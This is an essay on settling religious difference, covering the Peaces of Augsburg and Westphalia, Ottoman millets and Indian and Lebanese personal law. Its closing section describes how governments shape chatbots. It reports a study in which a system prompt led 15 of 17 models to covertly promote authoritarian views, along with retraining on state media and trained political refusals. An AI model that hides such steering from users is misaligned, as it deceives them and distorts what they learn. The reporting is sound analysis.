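Some of Gray's minimum conditions also need more support than this premise gives them. It leads fairly directly to a ban on torture, but it does not lead directly to the requirement that citizens can remove their government without violence, since a king whom nobody can remove might look after everyone's basic interests. Gray could argue from experience that such rulers usually come to abuse their power, but then he should be willing to make exceptions for any who do not. If he thinks instead that people have a right to remove their rulers however well those rulers behave, this part of his minimum is very close to the liberalism whose universal authority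 he denies.

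## Settling religious difference by territory

The German rulers who agreed to the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 believed in one true church but disagreed about which it was. They made peace through a territorial settlement, in which the rules that bind people depend on where they live, and did not need Gray's pluralism to do so.

The Holy Roman Empire then contained several hundred principalities, church lands and self-governing cities under an elected emperor. The rulers and cities with a seat in its assembly, the Imperial Diet, were called its estates. Many of them had become Lutheran since the 1520s, and the Lutheran and Catholic sides had fought wars in 1546–47 and 1552 in which neither won a lasting victory. According to *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555*, Emperor Charles V refused to take responsibility for a religious peace, but his brother Ferdinand embraced one to avoid further conflict.

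### The Peace of Augsburg

The central clauses of *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, as translated in German History in Documents and Images, are promises not to attack. In section 15, the emperor and the estates promise neither to make war on any estate because it is Lutheran nor to force it to give up its faith against its conscience. Section 16 gives Catholic estates the same security. The conscience meant here is the ruler's, and neither section protects a subject who disagrees with him.

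A ruler could choose his subjects' religion because no other estate could lawfully stop him, though no clause in the translation states outright that he may. Section 23 forbids estates to win over another ruler's subjects or take them under their protection. Lawyers later summed up the arrangement as "whose the rule, his the religion". Schorn-Schuette writes in *Freiheit und Toleranz* that the right to fix the confession belonged to the estates, not to individuals.

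Subjects received a right to emigrate instead. Under section 24, Catholics and Lutherans could leave with their families and sell their property. They first had to pay any taxes they owed and, if they were serfs, a reasonable price for their freedom.

The ruler could choose only Catholicism or Lutheranism. Section 17 excluded everyone else from the peace. It did not name the Calvinists, who had little support among German rulers in 1555, but it excluded them along with the Anabaptists, who baptised only adults. When the Elector Palatine, Frederick III, adopted Calvinism a few years later, he claimed that he still accepted the Augsburg Confession, the Lutheran statement of faith. Other princes doubted this, but they did not expel him from the peace. Anabaptist farmers lacked the power that let a ruler like Frederick survive the exclusion.

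Bishops and abbots who governed territories had less choice than dukes. Under section 18, a church prince who became a Protestant lost his office and its lands, and a Catholic successor took over. The two sides could not agree on this rule, so Ferdinand imposed it on the emperor's authority. In 1582 the Archbishop of Cologne converted, and soon married and tried to keep his principality. He was one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, so if he had stayed in office, Protestants would have held four of the seven votes. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out.

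Section 27 makes an exception to the territorial rule for cities where both religions were already practised. Both had to continue, and neither side could try to abolish the other's worship.

The parties described the whole peace as provisional until Christians reunited, but they agreed in section 25 that it would remain in force even if every attempt at reunion failed. They kept the hope of agreement that Gray associates with rational consensus, but did not make peace depend on it.

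### A Calvinist household

A Calvinist weaver living with his wife and children in the Lutheran duchy of Württemberg in 1570 could keep his house and customers by conforming. But he would then have to take communion in a church whose teaching about the bread and wine he rejected, and his children would learn the Lutheran catechism.

He could also worship secretly at home. If officials discovered him, the duke could punish or expel him. The weaver could not complain that this broke the peace, because section 17 excludes him from it. The Elector Palatine, who shares the weaver's faith and rules nearby, must not protect him.

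The weaver's last option is to leave. Section 24 mentions only Catholics and Lutherans, so it gives him no clear right to emigrate, though a duke who wants no Calvinists may be glad to let him go. He has to sell his house to neighbours who know he is in a hurry, and he may not find enough work in a new town.

Suppose he moves to Heidelberg, the Elector Palatine's capital. Frederick dies in 1576, and his son Louis, a Lutheran, dismisses the Calvinist clergy. The weaver now has to conform, hide or move again. Louis dies in 1583, and the regent restores Calvinism. A Heidelberg family that always followed its ruler would have changed religion twice in seven years. The right to emigrate protects a family much less if the official religion of its new home can change when the ruler dies.

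### What the Peace of Westphalia changed

The Thirty Years War began in 1618 and ended with the Peace of Westphalia, two treaties negotiated at Osnabrück and Münster. The Osnabrück treaty (much of it translated in German History in Documents and Images) confirmed and amended the Peace of Augsburg. Article VII extended the peace to the Reformed, the usual German name for Calvinists.

The most ingenious change was to make 1624 a reference year. Whichever side had held a church or monastery on 1 January of that year would keep it or get it back. The rights of subjects whose religion differed from their ruler's depended on how they had worshipped that year.

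| Worship in 1624 | What the ruler had to allow after 1648 |
|---|---|
| Public | Public worship |
| Private only | Private worship, in a place set aside for it and with a preacher |
| None | Devotions at home, services in a neighbouring territory, and schools abroad or private teachers |

Protestants had wanted a year earlier than 1624 and Catholics a later one, each preferring a time when it had held more. No theologian thought the year had religious significance, but people who disagreed about religion could agree on evidence of what had happened in it. Witnesses and account books could show who had said Mass in a village church that year, whereas no court could convince both sides on whether the Mass was idolatry. The rule was hard on people who had started a congregation in 1625, and it made the religious map depend on the accidents of a war.

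It also reduced the importance of the ruler's own faith. When Augustus of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to gain the Polish crown, his Lutheran subjects remained Lutheran. Under the terms of 1555 he could have told them to convert or leave.

Article V also protected dissenters in civil life. Guilds could not exclude them because of their religion, and they could inherit property, enter hospitals and have an honourable burial. If the weaver's family had stayed in Württemberg and kept its faith, his great-grandchildren could have claimed these protections through Article VII. They could have prayed at home without hiding it and walked to a Reformed service across the border.

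However, they could not be sure of staying. The German History translation's editors think the treaty effectively abolished the ruler's power to make subjects choose between conformity and emigration, but Schmidt writes in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State* that rulers could still force subjects to leave at three years' notice. The text favours Schmidt, because section 36 of Article V deals with subjects whose lord orders them to emigrate. It lets them sell their property or leave it with relatives, and come back freely to look after it. These terms for exile are better than those of 1555.

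At the imperial level, the treaty prevented the larger religious party from outvoting the smaller. When the Catholic and Protestant estates disagreed as two parties, they had to negotiate as separate bodies and reach a friendly settlement. Schmidt notes that this could easily have caused deadlock, since Protestants only had to present a dispute as religious to escape the Catholic majority. In practice they used the procedure very rarely. Usually the parties settled beforehand or gave up on a decision that might have broken the constitution.

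In Augsburg, Biberach, Dinkelsbühl and Ravensburg, Catholics and Protestants had to divide public offices equally, whatever their numbers. Augsburg had a clear Protestant majority in 1648 but a Catholic one by the end of the eighteenth century. The equal division survived this change, unlike Lebanon's fixed ratio of seats. Augsburg's citizens could not easily have fought over the division, because the Empire's courts and the other estates backed it.

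### Did 1648 create sovereign states?

International relations scholars have often treated 1648 as the beginning of a system of sovereign states, each free to arrange its religion without interference. In *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth*, Osiander (2001) argues that they have been judging the present against a largely imaginary past, which he blames on nineteenth- and twentieth-century writers' preoccupation with sovereignty. Oxford University Press's blog (2014) likewise reports that neither of the Westphalian treaties mentions state sovereignty or religious neutrality as a principle of international organisation.

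Schmidt explains that Article VIII confirmed the princes' authority over their territories along with other old privileges, but that the emperor consistently rejected the word "sovereignty". The princes could make alliances, but not against the emperor, the Empire or the peace itself, and they remained subject to imperial courts. Schmidt says they gave up power over religion, practically bargaining away their right to set a binding faith.

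This last phrase is a little too strong. *Denn es sind ja die Deutschen* (1998) points out that the treaty granted only limited freedom of belief, and that Article V expressly dealt with the estates' own rights over religion. The Habsburgs kept most of the old power in their own lands, where they had to tolerate Protestants only in Silesia and Lower Austria. Even so, contrary to the usual story, a prince who wanted to choose his subjects' religion had more freedom in 1555 than in 1648.

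### How mixed communities lived

In *Divided by Faith* (2007), the historian Benjamin Kaplan collects evidence from across Europe that many people of different faiths lived close together and found practical ways to do so, even where no treaty provided for it. In the late sixteenth century, thousands of Viennese Protestants walked out of the city on Sundays to hear sermons on a nobleman's estate at Hernals. When the negotiators at Osnabrück allowed dissenters to attend services in a neighbouring territory, they gave legal protection to something people already did.

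Kaplan also describes the Dutch house churches, where Catholics worshipped behind the fronts of ordinary homes. Neighbours and magistrates usually knew about these churches but tolerated them as long as the buildings had no towers or bells and the worshippers did not process down the street. Public rituals caused much of the violence he records, since a Protestant who put up with a Catholic baker might still attack a procession that required him to take off his hat.

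This evidence supports Horton's broad account of why people accept a modus vivendi. Few of the neighbours Kaplan describes approved of each other's religion, but they needed customers and were used to living side by side. Such peace could be limited, however. The historian Étienne François found that Catholics and Protestants in Augsburg shared streets and trades for generations but rarely married each other or converted. This separation did no obvious harm to the peace, but it should discourage anyone who hopes, as Rawls does, that coexistence will gradually become agreement.

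### Does the Thirty Years War count against Augsburg?

The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth of the Empire's people, which makes the Peace of Augsburg look like a failure. The negotiators of 1648 gave this view some support when they began Article V of the Treaty of Osnabrück by stating that grievances between the estates of the two confessions were the main cause of the war.

But the peace had lasted for sixty-three years, apart from local conflicts such as the one in Cologne. France had a series of religious civil wars in the same period. The Thirty Years' War also began in Bohemia, where Protestants relied on a separate royal charter of 1609. It grew because Spain, Denmark, Sweden and France had their own aims. Catholic France paid for Protestant Sweden's army and later joined the war on the same side. A perfect religious settlement in Germany would not have removed the rivalry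 between the French and Spanish crowns.

The settlement caused some of the disputes that made the Empire more prone to war. *Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555* describes it as a compromise whose omissions and ambiguities led to many later conflicts. One of these was over church property. Section 19 let Protestant rulers keep much of what they had already seized, but excluded property that clergy had still possessed in 1552 or later. Protestants went on taking church lands anyway. In 1629, when Emperor Ferdinand II was winning the war, he ordered them to return everything taken since 1552, which helped turn even cautious Lutheran princes against him.

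The mixed cities caused trouble too. In Donauwörth, where most citizens were Protestants, crowds attacked Catholic processions in 1606 and 1607. The emperor outlawed the city, and the Duke of Bavaria occupied it and made it Catholic. Under section 27, both religions should have continued there, but the party enforcing the law had an interest in breaking it. Protestant princes formed a military alliance the next year, and Catholic princes soon formed another.

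These failures are evidence against a settlement with no trusted way of interpreting its terms, and against leaving out a religion that some powerful princes later adopted. They are weaker evidence against settling religious difference by territory, which the negotiators of 1648 continued to do. According to the encyclopedia article *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)*, the Empire recovered internal peace only after 1648, when its members removed the effects of the religious split from their common public life.

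The revised terms probably explain part of this, though it is impossible to tell from one case how much. Schmidt thinks they soon made conflict less likely by giving subjects and church princes certainty about their rights. But Germans were also exhausted, and many rulers had come to doubt that they could gain much by fighting for religion. The costs of war, in Fearon's sense, had risen relative to the prize, so even the terms of 1555 might have lasted longer if adopted in 1648.

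### Minorities, exile and outside interference

The Peace of Augsburg was close to Rawls's idea of a modus vivendi as a treaty between states. It was fairly successful as a treaty, but a Catholic duke and a Lutheran duke could both honor it while each drove out the other's fellow believers. A territorial settlement can therefore secure coexistence between regimes even when none of them meets Gray's minimum conditions, which rule out religious persecution. Augsburg also shows why it matters whose acceptance Horton's test requires, since the weaver never accepted the princes' bargain.

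Emigration was a poor substitute for protection, even after 1648. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants. He avoided the three-year rule by calling them rebels, and gave those without property eight days to leave. Protestant rulers protested, and the refugees were lucky that the King of Prussia wanted them and had empty farmland in East Prussia, where he settled most of them. A right to leave is of little use unless another ruler admits the emigrants, and neither settlement required any ruler to do so.

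The treaty of 1648 did more for people who stayed. Schmidt emphasises that subjects could enforce their freedom of conscience in court. Article XVII made all parties to the treaty responsible for defending it, without distinction of religion, and obliged them to help an injured party if three years of peaceful efforts failed. France and Sweden could therefore claim an interest in how German rulers behaved, but Schmidt finds that the clause did not lead foreign powers to intervene in the Empire's internal affairs. Louis XIV used it for diplomatic pressure but never formally invoked it.

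German princes were more willing to interfere. In 1719 the Elector Palatine, by then a Catholic, took the main church in Heidelberg from the Calvinists and banned their catechism. Prussia, Hanover and other Protestant states complained and closed Catholic churches in their own lands until he gave way. The descendants of people like the weaver now had the foreign protectors that the terms of 1555 had denied them. But the method was ugly, because it punished Catholics in places like Prussia who had done nothing to the Calvinists of Heidelberg.

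Rulers accepted these limits largely because each had fellow believers living under other rulers. A Lutheran prince tolerated Catholic worship in his own villages partly to protect Lutherans in Bavaria or Mainz. This helps Gray's case because it suggests that opposed regimes can agree to protect minorities without first agreeing on a theory of human rights. Contrary to the myth of 1648, this protection does not depend on letting every ruler govern without outside interference.

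The same bargaining explains why some groups were excluded. Article VII ends by forbidding the Empire to tolerate any religion besides the three it recognised. Anabaptists had no prince to represent them at Osnabrück and no territory where anyone could retaliate on their behalf. Some rulers still let them stay. In 1664 the Elector Palatine admitted Mennonites, the largest Anabaptist group, because the war had left him short of farmers, but he charged them a special tax and restricted the size of their meetings.

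## Settling religious difference by personal law

The Calvinist weaver in Lutheran Württemberg had to conform, hide or move because the rules about religion depended on where he lived. A state can instead attach some of its laws to people. Under personal law, a person's religious community determines which rules and courts govern their marriage, divorce and inheritance, wherever in the state they live. In Ottoman Salonica, a Jewish couple could divorce before a rabbi, while the Greek family next door could take a dispute over a will to its bishop. Both families paid taxes to the sultan, whose officials kept public order.

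Such a system needs a rule about who belongs to each community. Jewish law traces membership through the mother and Islamic law through the father, so both communities may claim the child of a Jewish woman and a Muslim man. Someone, such as a bishop, an elected council or a state judge, must have authority to say what a community's law is. The system also needs rules for mixed cases, such as a Christian who sues a Muslim or wants to marry one, and rules about whether people can leave their community and whether they can then belong to none. The state cannot leave all this to the communities, because two of them may give incompatible answers.

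### How uniform was the Ottoman system?

In the traditional account of the Ottoman Empire, three non-Muslim communities governed themselves from the 1450s until the First World War: the Greek Orthodox, the Armenians and the Jews. Each community, or millet, had its own religious head, courts and schools. Its members paid a special tax, wore distinctive dress and needed a licence to build a place of worship. The political philosopher Kymlicka (1996) relies on this account in *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance* and calls the system "a federation of theocracies".

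The historian Braude (2014), in *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire*, thinks much of this history is myth. In an essay first published in 1982, he argues that Ottoman officials before the nineteenth century seldom used the word "millet" for their own non-Muslim subjects. He also says the stories of Sultan Mehmed II founding the three communities came from later writers who wanted their community's privileges to seem ancient. Jewish chroniclers, for example, turned Moses Capsali, a rabbi with authority in Constantinople, into the head of all the empire's Jews. Braude concludes that arrangements in the early centuries varied by time and place, without a uniform system.

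His claim about the word is slightly too strong, since Ottoman registers contain occasional earlier uses of it for Christian subjects. But it became common there only in the early nineteenth century, and the government made no comparable arrangement with Jewish leaders until the 1830s. The encyclopedia article *Millet System* likewise says that nineteenth-century reforms "to a large degree, created" the system as people usually understand it.

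Barkey and Gavrilis's *The Ottoman Millet System* describes a series of ad hoc negotiations with the heads of the religious communities. Philosophers are therefore mistaken when they cite the Ottomans as proof that a uniform system of self-governing communities can last five hundred years. The actual history fits Horton's account of modus vivendi better than a uniform system would, because it consists of many settlements that officials and clergy kept revising.

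The boundaries were also looser than the traditional account suggests. Christians and Jews often took family disputes to the Muslim judge, and some women did so to get a larger share of an inheritance. But non-Muslims were not equal to Muslims in his court, since a Christian's testimony generally did not count against a Muslim. Until the 1840s, a Muslim who became a Christian could be executed.

### Toleration of groups and liberty within them

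Kymlicka's philosophical argument does not depend on the disputed history. Rawls often writes as though toleration means individual freedom of conscience. Kymlicka replies that a state can also tolerate groups and let each group punish its own heretics. The wars between Catholics and Protestants showed that religions need to tolerate each other, but not that a religion must tolerate dissent among its members. In *On Toleration* (1997), Walzer adds that Ottoman subjects had no rights of conscience against their own community and everyone had to belong to one.

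Kymlicka's modern example is *Hofer v. Hofer*, a Canadian case about the Hutterites, a Christian sect whose members live in farming colonies and own everything in common. A colony expelled two men for apostasy. The men, who had worked there all their lives, asked for a share of its assets, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the colony. One judge dissented, arguing that people are not free to change their religion if doing so means losing everything they have.

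Kymlicka thinks liberals can explain why the dissenting judge was right only by saying that people have a basic interest in being able to question and revise their beliefs. He doubts that Rawls can confine this claim to politics, because a right to leave one's religion changes private life too.

He may be asking for more than liberals need. Someone who has already lost her faith suffers if a religious court can punish her for it, whether or not the ability to revise one's beliefs is generally valuable, and we can object to the punishment for that reason. But this objection would not justify making Hutterite children learn about other ways of life. Liberals probably do need something like Kymlicka's premise to justify that.

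Kymlicka is more cautious about what governments should do. He says that liberals are not entitled to impose even a correct liberal theory on groups that reject it, and should usually negotiate instead. Gray could agree with much of this, but his own minimum conditions rule out religious persecution, and heretics are no better off if the sultan lets their bishop jail them than if he jails them himself.

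### India's personal laws

In 1772, British officials in Bengal decided to apply Hindu law to Hindus and Muslim law to Muslims in disputes about marriage and inheritance. Independent India kept separate personal laws, which state judges apply. In the 1950s, Parliament rewrote Hindu family law, which it also applied to Buddhists, Jains and Sikhs, but it left much of Muslim family law uncodified. Article 44 of the constitution directs the state to try to secure a uniform civil code. Raghav, in *One Uniform Civil Code, many state versions*, explains that courts cannot enforce this article, so a legislature has to pass the code.

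The Shah Bano case shows how hard it can be to say who speaks for a community. Shah Bano's husband, a lawyer in Indore, divorced her in 1978 after more than forty years of marriage. On the usual reading of Muslim law, he owed her support only for the *iddat*, a waiting period of about three months. She instead claimed support under a section of the criminal procedure code that required men of any religion to support a former wife who could not support herself. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld an award of 179.20 rupees a month.

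The judges could have said only that the general law applied to everybody, but they also argued that the Quran supported Shah Bano's claim, and regretted that Article 44 had become a dead letter. Many Muslim organisations protested against non-Muslim judges interpreting the Quran for them. Later that year, after months of pressure, she publicly disowned the judgment in her favour.

Parliament responded with the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act of 1986, which required the husband to make a "reasonable and fair provision" for his former wife within the three-month waiting period. If she could not support herself afterwards, she had to turn to her relatives and then to a board that manages Muslim charitable property. The couple could choose the general law instead, but only if both agreed. The Supreme Court later restored most of what the act had seemed to take away. In 2001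 it upheld the act but read it to mean that the husband must provide for her whole future within the waiting period. In 2024 it held that divorced Muslim women could use the general law as well.

Shayara Bano's husband divorced her in 2015 with a letter that declared *talaq*, or divorce, three times. Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled three to two that this form of instant divorce had no legal effect. Two of the majority thought it so arbitrary that it violated the constitutional right to equality. The third, Kurian Joseph, held that it was contrary to the Quran and therefore not part of Muslim law. So the case did not establish that constitutional rights override personal law in general. In 2019 Parliament made instant divorce a crime with up to three years in prison. Critics questioned why a man should be jailed for words that no longer ended his marriage, and how he could support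 his wife from prison.

### The new state codes

Shayara Bano comes from Uttarakhand, whose uniform civil code came into force in January 2025. Other states governed by the BJP, the Hindu nationalist party in power nationally, are following. According to Hindustan Times' *After Uttarakhand, Gujarat and Assam UCC Bills cleared by President Murmu*, the president assented to the Gujarat and Assam bills in September 2026. But The New Indian Express' *Assam govt forms panel to draft rules for implementation of UCC* cites a state order of 13 October that still treated Assam's bill as awaiting assent. Both states had to issue rules before their codes could take effect. The Sentinel's *Uniform Civil Code* reports that Madhya Pradesh passed a bill in July and that the national government wants all 21 states governed by the BJP and its allies to have codes by 2029.

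Gujarat's code gives sons and daughters equal property rights, bans polygamy and requires every divorce to go through a court, according to Hindustan Times' *Gujarat UCC Bill gets President Murmu's assent*. People can still marry with religious rites such as the Muslim *nikah*. Supporters present the code as a victory for women, while opposition members have called it anti-Muslim.

These codes only partly replace personal law with territorial rule. They exempt the Scheduled Tribes, indigenous communities that the constitution recognises, so many people's family law still depends on the group they belong to. The Hitavada's *President's nod to Guj UCC* (2026) notes that Gujarat's code also covers residents living outside the state. A Gujarati in Mumbai may therefore remain under her home state's law, much as an Ottoman Jew remained under Jewish law when moving between cities. Raghav quotes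 a lawyer who expects disputes over which state's code applies to a particular person.

Amar Ujala's *नैनीताल हाईकोर्ट* reports that eleven petitions in the Uttarakhand High Court challenge the code. The petitioners say it violates religious freedom, and object to its rules on Muslim marriage, divorce and inheritance. They also object to the compulsory registration of unmarried couples who live together, a requirement that has little to do with ending inequality between religions.

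### An interfaith couple in India and Lebanon

Suppose Leila, a Muslim, and Joseph, a Catholic, want to marry without either converting. Muslim law in India does not allow her to marry a Christian. Joseph could become a Muslim, but several Indian states now require people to notify a magistrate before they convert.

India's Special Marriage Act of 1954, an optional civil law, lets couples of different religions marry before an official and keep their religions. The general laws of divorce and inheritance then apply to both partners. But the official must display a notice of the intended marriage for thirty days, which gives hostile relatives time to find the couple.

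Civil marriage can also leave a person's membership in their religious community in doubt. In 2012 the Gujarat High Court held that a Parsi woman who had married a Hindu under the act had taken her husband's religion. The Supreme Court later doubted this, but meanwhile her community could refuse to let her attend her parents' funerals.

If Leila and Joseph live in Uttarakhand, they can marry under the state's code, which sets no condition about religion. But if they live together first without registering, they can be jailed for up to three months or fined up to 10,000 rupees, according to National Herald's *Uttarakhand HC denies police protection to live-in couple*. A uniform code can therefore free a woman from her community's family law and still leave her less protected from her family. On 28 November 2026, the High Court refused to protect a 24-year-old woman and her 20-year-old partner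 from her family, because they had not registered and he was too young to marry. Yet in October, in *Sitara vs State Of Uttarakhand* (2026), the state's own lawyer had told the same court that the state was constitutionally obliged to keep another unregistered couple safe.

Lebanon recognises eighteen religious communities, which share fifteen personal status codes, and has no civil marriage of its own. A Muslim court would not marry Leila, a Muslim, to Joseph, a Christian, unless he converted, so they would probably fly to Cyprus to marry, as many Lebanese couples do. The state would register their Cypriot marriage, and Lebanese civil courts would apply Cypriot law if they divorced. Officials would normally enter their children under Joseph's community. The couple would still be subject to Lebanese inheritance law, which generally stops a Christian from inheriting from a Muslim except by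 will.

Couples without the money or papers to travel have fewer options. In 2013 the interior ministry registered the marriage of Kholoud Sukkarieh and Nidal Darwish, who had removed their sects from the state's records and married before a notary in Lebanon. Later ministers refused to register couples who did the same. In 1998 the cabinet had approved a bill for optional civil marriage. Christian and Muslim clergy both opposed the bill, to the detriment of members of their faiths who wanted to marry each other, and the prime minister never sent it to parliament.

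### A woman who no longer believes

Zahra, a Shia Muslim, has lost her faith and wants to leave her violent husband. They have a five-year-old son. In India she can ask an ordinary court for a divorce under a 1939 law for Muslim wives, which lists cruelty among the grounds. The court will decide custody mainly on the basis of the boy's welfare.

Inheritance is harder for Zahra because, under Indian Muslim law, her brother will receive twice her share of their father's estate, and their father can leave no more than a third of it by will without his heirs' consent. In 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a petition from Safiya P. M., a woman from Kerala who no longer believes in Islam and wants people like her to be able to choose the general succession law. In Uttarakhand, Zahra would already receive the same share as her brother.

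In Lebanon, Zahra would have to ask a Shia religious court for her divorce. Her husband could divorce her whenever he liked, but she would generally need his consent, a clause in their marriage contract or an order from a religious authority. Shia courts normally give the father custody of boys from the age of two, so she could lose custody of her son if she left.

She could strike her religion from the state's records or join another community that accepted her, but neither step would normally remove her existing marriage from the Shia court's jurisdiction. Changing community works better for people who plan ahead. Some Sunni fathers with no sons have registered as Shias, because Shia law lets daughters inherit what Sunni law would give to their uncles.

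Lebanon's arrangement may be a modus vivendi among its religious leaders, but Zahra can reasonably deny that she is a party to it. She cannot easily leave, so her continued membership is poor evidence that she accepts the arrangement.

### Shachar's proposal

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal theorist Ayelet Shachar looks for a way to help women like Zahra without making them choose between their rights and their community. She worries that when a state hands family law to a group, it gives more power to the members who already have it. This often harms women, because groups use marriage and birth to decide who belongs.

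Shachar would divide authority within family law so that neither a religious court nor a state court controlled a whole dispute. A religious court might decide whether two people are married, while a state court divided their property and set maintenance. If the court responsible for a matter gave a member of the community no adequate remedy, she could take it to the other court and remain in her community. Shachar hopes both authorities would then treat people better to avoid losing them.

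Some historical evidence supports her. In the early twentieth century, courts in British India held that a Muslim woman's marriage ended if she left Islam, and some women in Punjab converted to escape their husbands. These conversions alarmed Muslim scholars, who backed the 1939 law that would let Zahra sue for divorce. The same law provided that leaving Islam would no longer end a marriage by itself. Community leaders accepted the reform because women could already end their marriages by leaving Islam.

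Shah Bano's case is less encouraging. The 1985 judgment roughly fitted Shachar's plan, since it left the religious divorce alone and let the state decide maintenance. But Shah Bano's community pressured her so much that she disowned the ruling. The 1986 act then made her choice of law depend on her husband's consent, which is the opposite of what Shachar wants.

Dividing authority is also difficult when control over one part of a dispute gives a spouse power over another part. Under Orthodox Jewish law, a wife cannot remarry until her husband gives her a *get*, a religious bill of divorce, and some husbands refuse until she gives up her claim to the house. A state judge can award her the house but cannot issue the *get*. Since 1983, New York has required a spouse who asks for a civil divorce to remove such barriers to the other's remarriage, but this doesn't help a wife who has to file for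 divorce herself.

### Gray and the Middle Ages

In the conversation Gardels reports, Gray finds a model for modus vivendi in the late Middle Ages, when kings, churches, cities and guilds had overlapping jurisdictions. None could dominate the others, so they had to negotiate. Gray shares Berlin's view that the period was in some respects "more civilized and more peaceable than our time". He admits that it also had systematic inequalities of power and discriminated against minority religions.

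This admission weakens his argument more than he allows. In twelfth-century England, a clergyman accused of murder could demand trial in a church court, which would not sentence him to death. Henry II tried to change this, quarrelled with Archbishop Thomas Becket, and had to concede much of the point after his knights killed Becket in 1170. The church could bargain because it was nearly as strong as the king. England's Jews also had courts for disputes among themselves but depended on the king's protection, and no other jurisdiction stopped Edward I when he expelled them in 1290.

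Gray's comparison with the world wars is also weak evidence for plural jurisdictions. Medieval rulers fought often, and they killed fewer people partly because they had smaller armies and no bombers.

### Personal law compared with territorial rule

Personal law is better for people who live among neighbours of another faith and want to keep their own family law. The weaver could have stayed in his house in Württemberg and married by Calvinist rules. It also suits groups too scattered to form a majority anywhere, as the Anabaptists were. They would still have needed a state willing to recognise them, and neither the terms of 1555 nor those of 1648 required any state to do so.

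Territorial law is better for Leila and Joseph. If everyone in a place has the same marriage law, officials don't need to know a couple's religion or choose between two religious codes. Territorial law also gives clergy less power over family life, unless the law itself is religious. Citizens who dislike the law can campaign to change it for everybody. Under personal law, Joseph may have no say in the Muslim rules that prevent his marriage. But a local majority can use a shared law to impose its customs, as Muslim critics of India's new codes fear.

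Neither personal law nor territorial division guarantees peace. Lebanon's communities kept their separate family laws throughout the civil war, while they fought over political power and much else. The German princes also went to war despite their territorial settlement, so it would be wrong to blame or credit personal law alone.

Leaving is hard under both territorial rule and personal law. Under territorial rule, a dissenter may have to sell her house, find work elsewhere and hope that another state admits her. Under personal law, she can keep her house and job and still lose her children, her inheritance or her family's company. Territorial rulers can remedy this by protecting dissenters where they live, as the rulers of 1648 partly did. A state that uses personal law can offer a general family law that any member of a religious community can use without permission from her husband or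 clergy. India's Special Marriage Act comes close to this for couples about to marry, but it does much less for Zahra, who married under religious law before she changed her mind.

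## How AI systems are fitted to different political regimes

A chatbot trained in one country and used in many others can carry rules across borders, much as a Gujarati in Mumbai may remain under the family law of her home state. If a company in Hangzhou trains a chatbot and a bank in Nairobi offers it to customers, Chinese law, Kenyan law, the company's policies and the bank's instructions can all affect its answers. Together these influences form an AI value regime, the rules and training that determine which values an AI system follows in a given deployment (a particular service for particular users). One system can therefore have several value regimes.

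### Where values enter a chatbot

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. If a user asks a chatbot to help with a petition against the closure of a village school, the reply depends on choices people make at five points.

An AI system can be fitted to a political regime as early as the selection of its training data. Developers gather text from websites, books and other sources, and filter out what they don't want. A government can tell them what to leave out, or supply text of its own. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, report that the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models.

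A government can also influence foreign models just by controlling what its own citizens publish. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in Nature that tested this. The researchers further trained Llama 2, an American model that had seen little or no Chinese state media, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time.

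Next, people or another AI system compare possible replies, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If the raters prefer "I can't help with that" to a draft petition, the model learns to refuse. Ball and Hackemann cite press reports that China's internet regulator makes companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

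Many developers also write rules of behaviour and use them in this later training. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, calls its rules the Model Spec. A government can require a rule by law or negotiate for one in a contract.

The fourth point is the operator's instructions. An operator is a business or agency that offers the model to its own users, and it can place hidden text, called a system prompt, before everything they type. This costs almost nothing, and a government can do it by becoming a customer. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models a system prompt that told them to secretly promote authoritarian views. It worked on 15 of them, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, or the Russian YandexGPT 5.

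Finally, a separate program may check the reply and block it. Financial Times journalists, cited by Ball and Hackemann, watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

Some companies let anyone download their models. If a school in Brazil runs one on its own computers, the company's system prompt and filters no longer apply, but the effects of training remain. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found censorship-like behaviour in several languages and in other models trained on R1's output. A filter on DeepSeek's own service could not explain these findings.

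A government with authority over the developer can therefore reach all five points. A government that is only a customer can write the system prompt and add filters, and may be able to pay for further training. A government with neither kind of influence can still block the service, as China blocked ChatGPT in 2023.

### OpenAI's policy and the version for the UAE

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a policy on adapting its models to different countries. It starts from the fact that few countries can build the most capable models themselves, though many want a version that suits their language, laws and customs. In Estonia, for example, OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the local curriculum.

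OpenAI says that in every deployment it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes. For products it offers directly to consumers, it also says that localization may change the language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must say in each reply what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything that OpenAI has added.

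These commitments do not fit together perfectly. Suppose a country forbids any mention of a massacre by its army. If ChatGPT describes the army's history without the massacre, it has changed the balance of facts, even if it notes that something was left out. The notice is still useful because the user then knows to look elsewhere. Similarly, readers of a newspaper under military censorship can see from a blank column that something was removed, which they might not realize if the editor had filled the space.

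The promises about facts and notices also do not clearly cover a version that a government orders for its own officials. This gap matters because the news site Semafor reported on the same day that OpenAI was working with G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42 is an AI group whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

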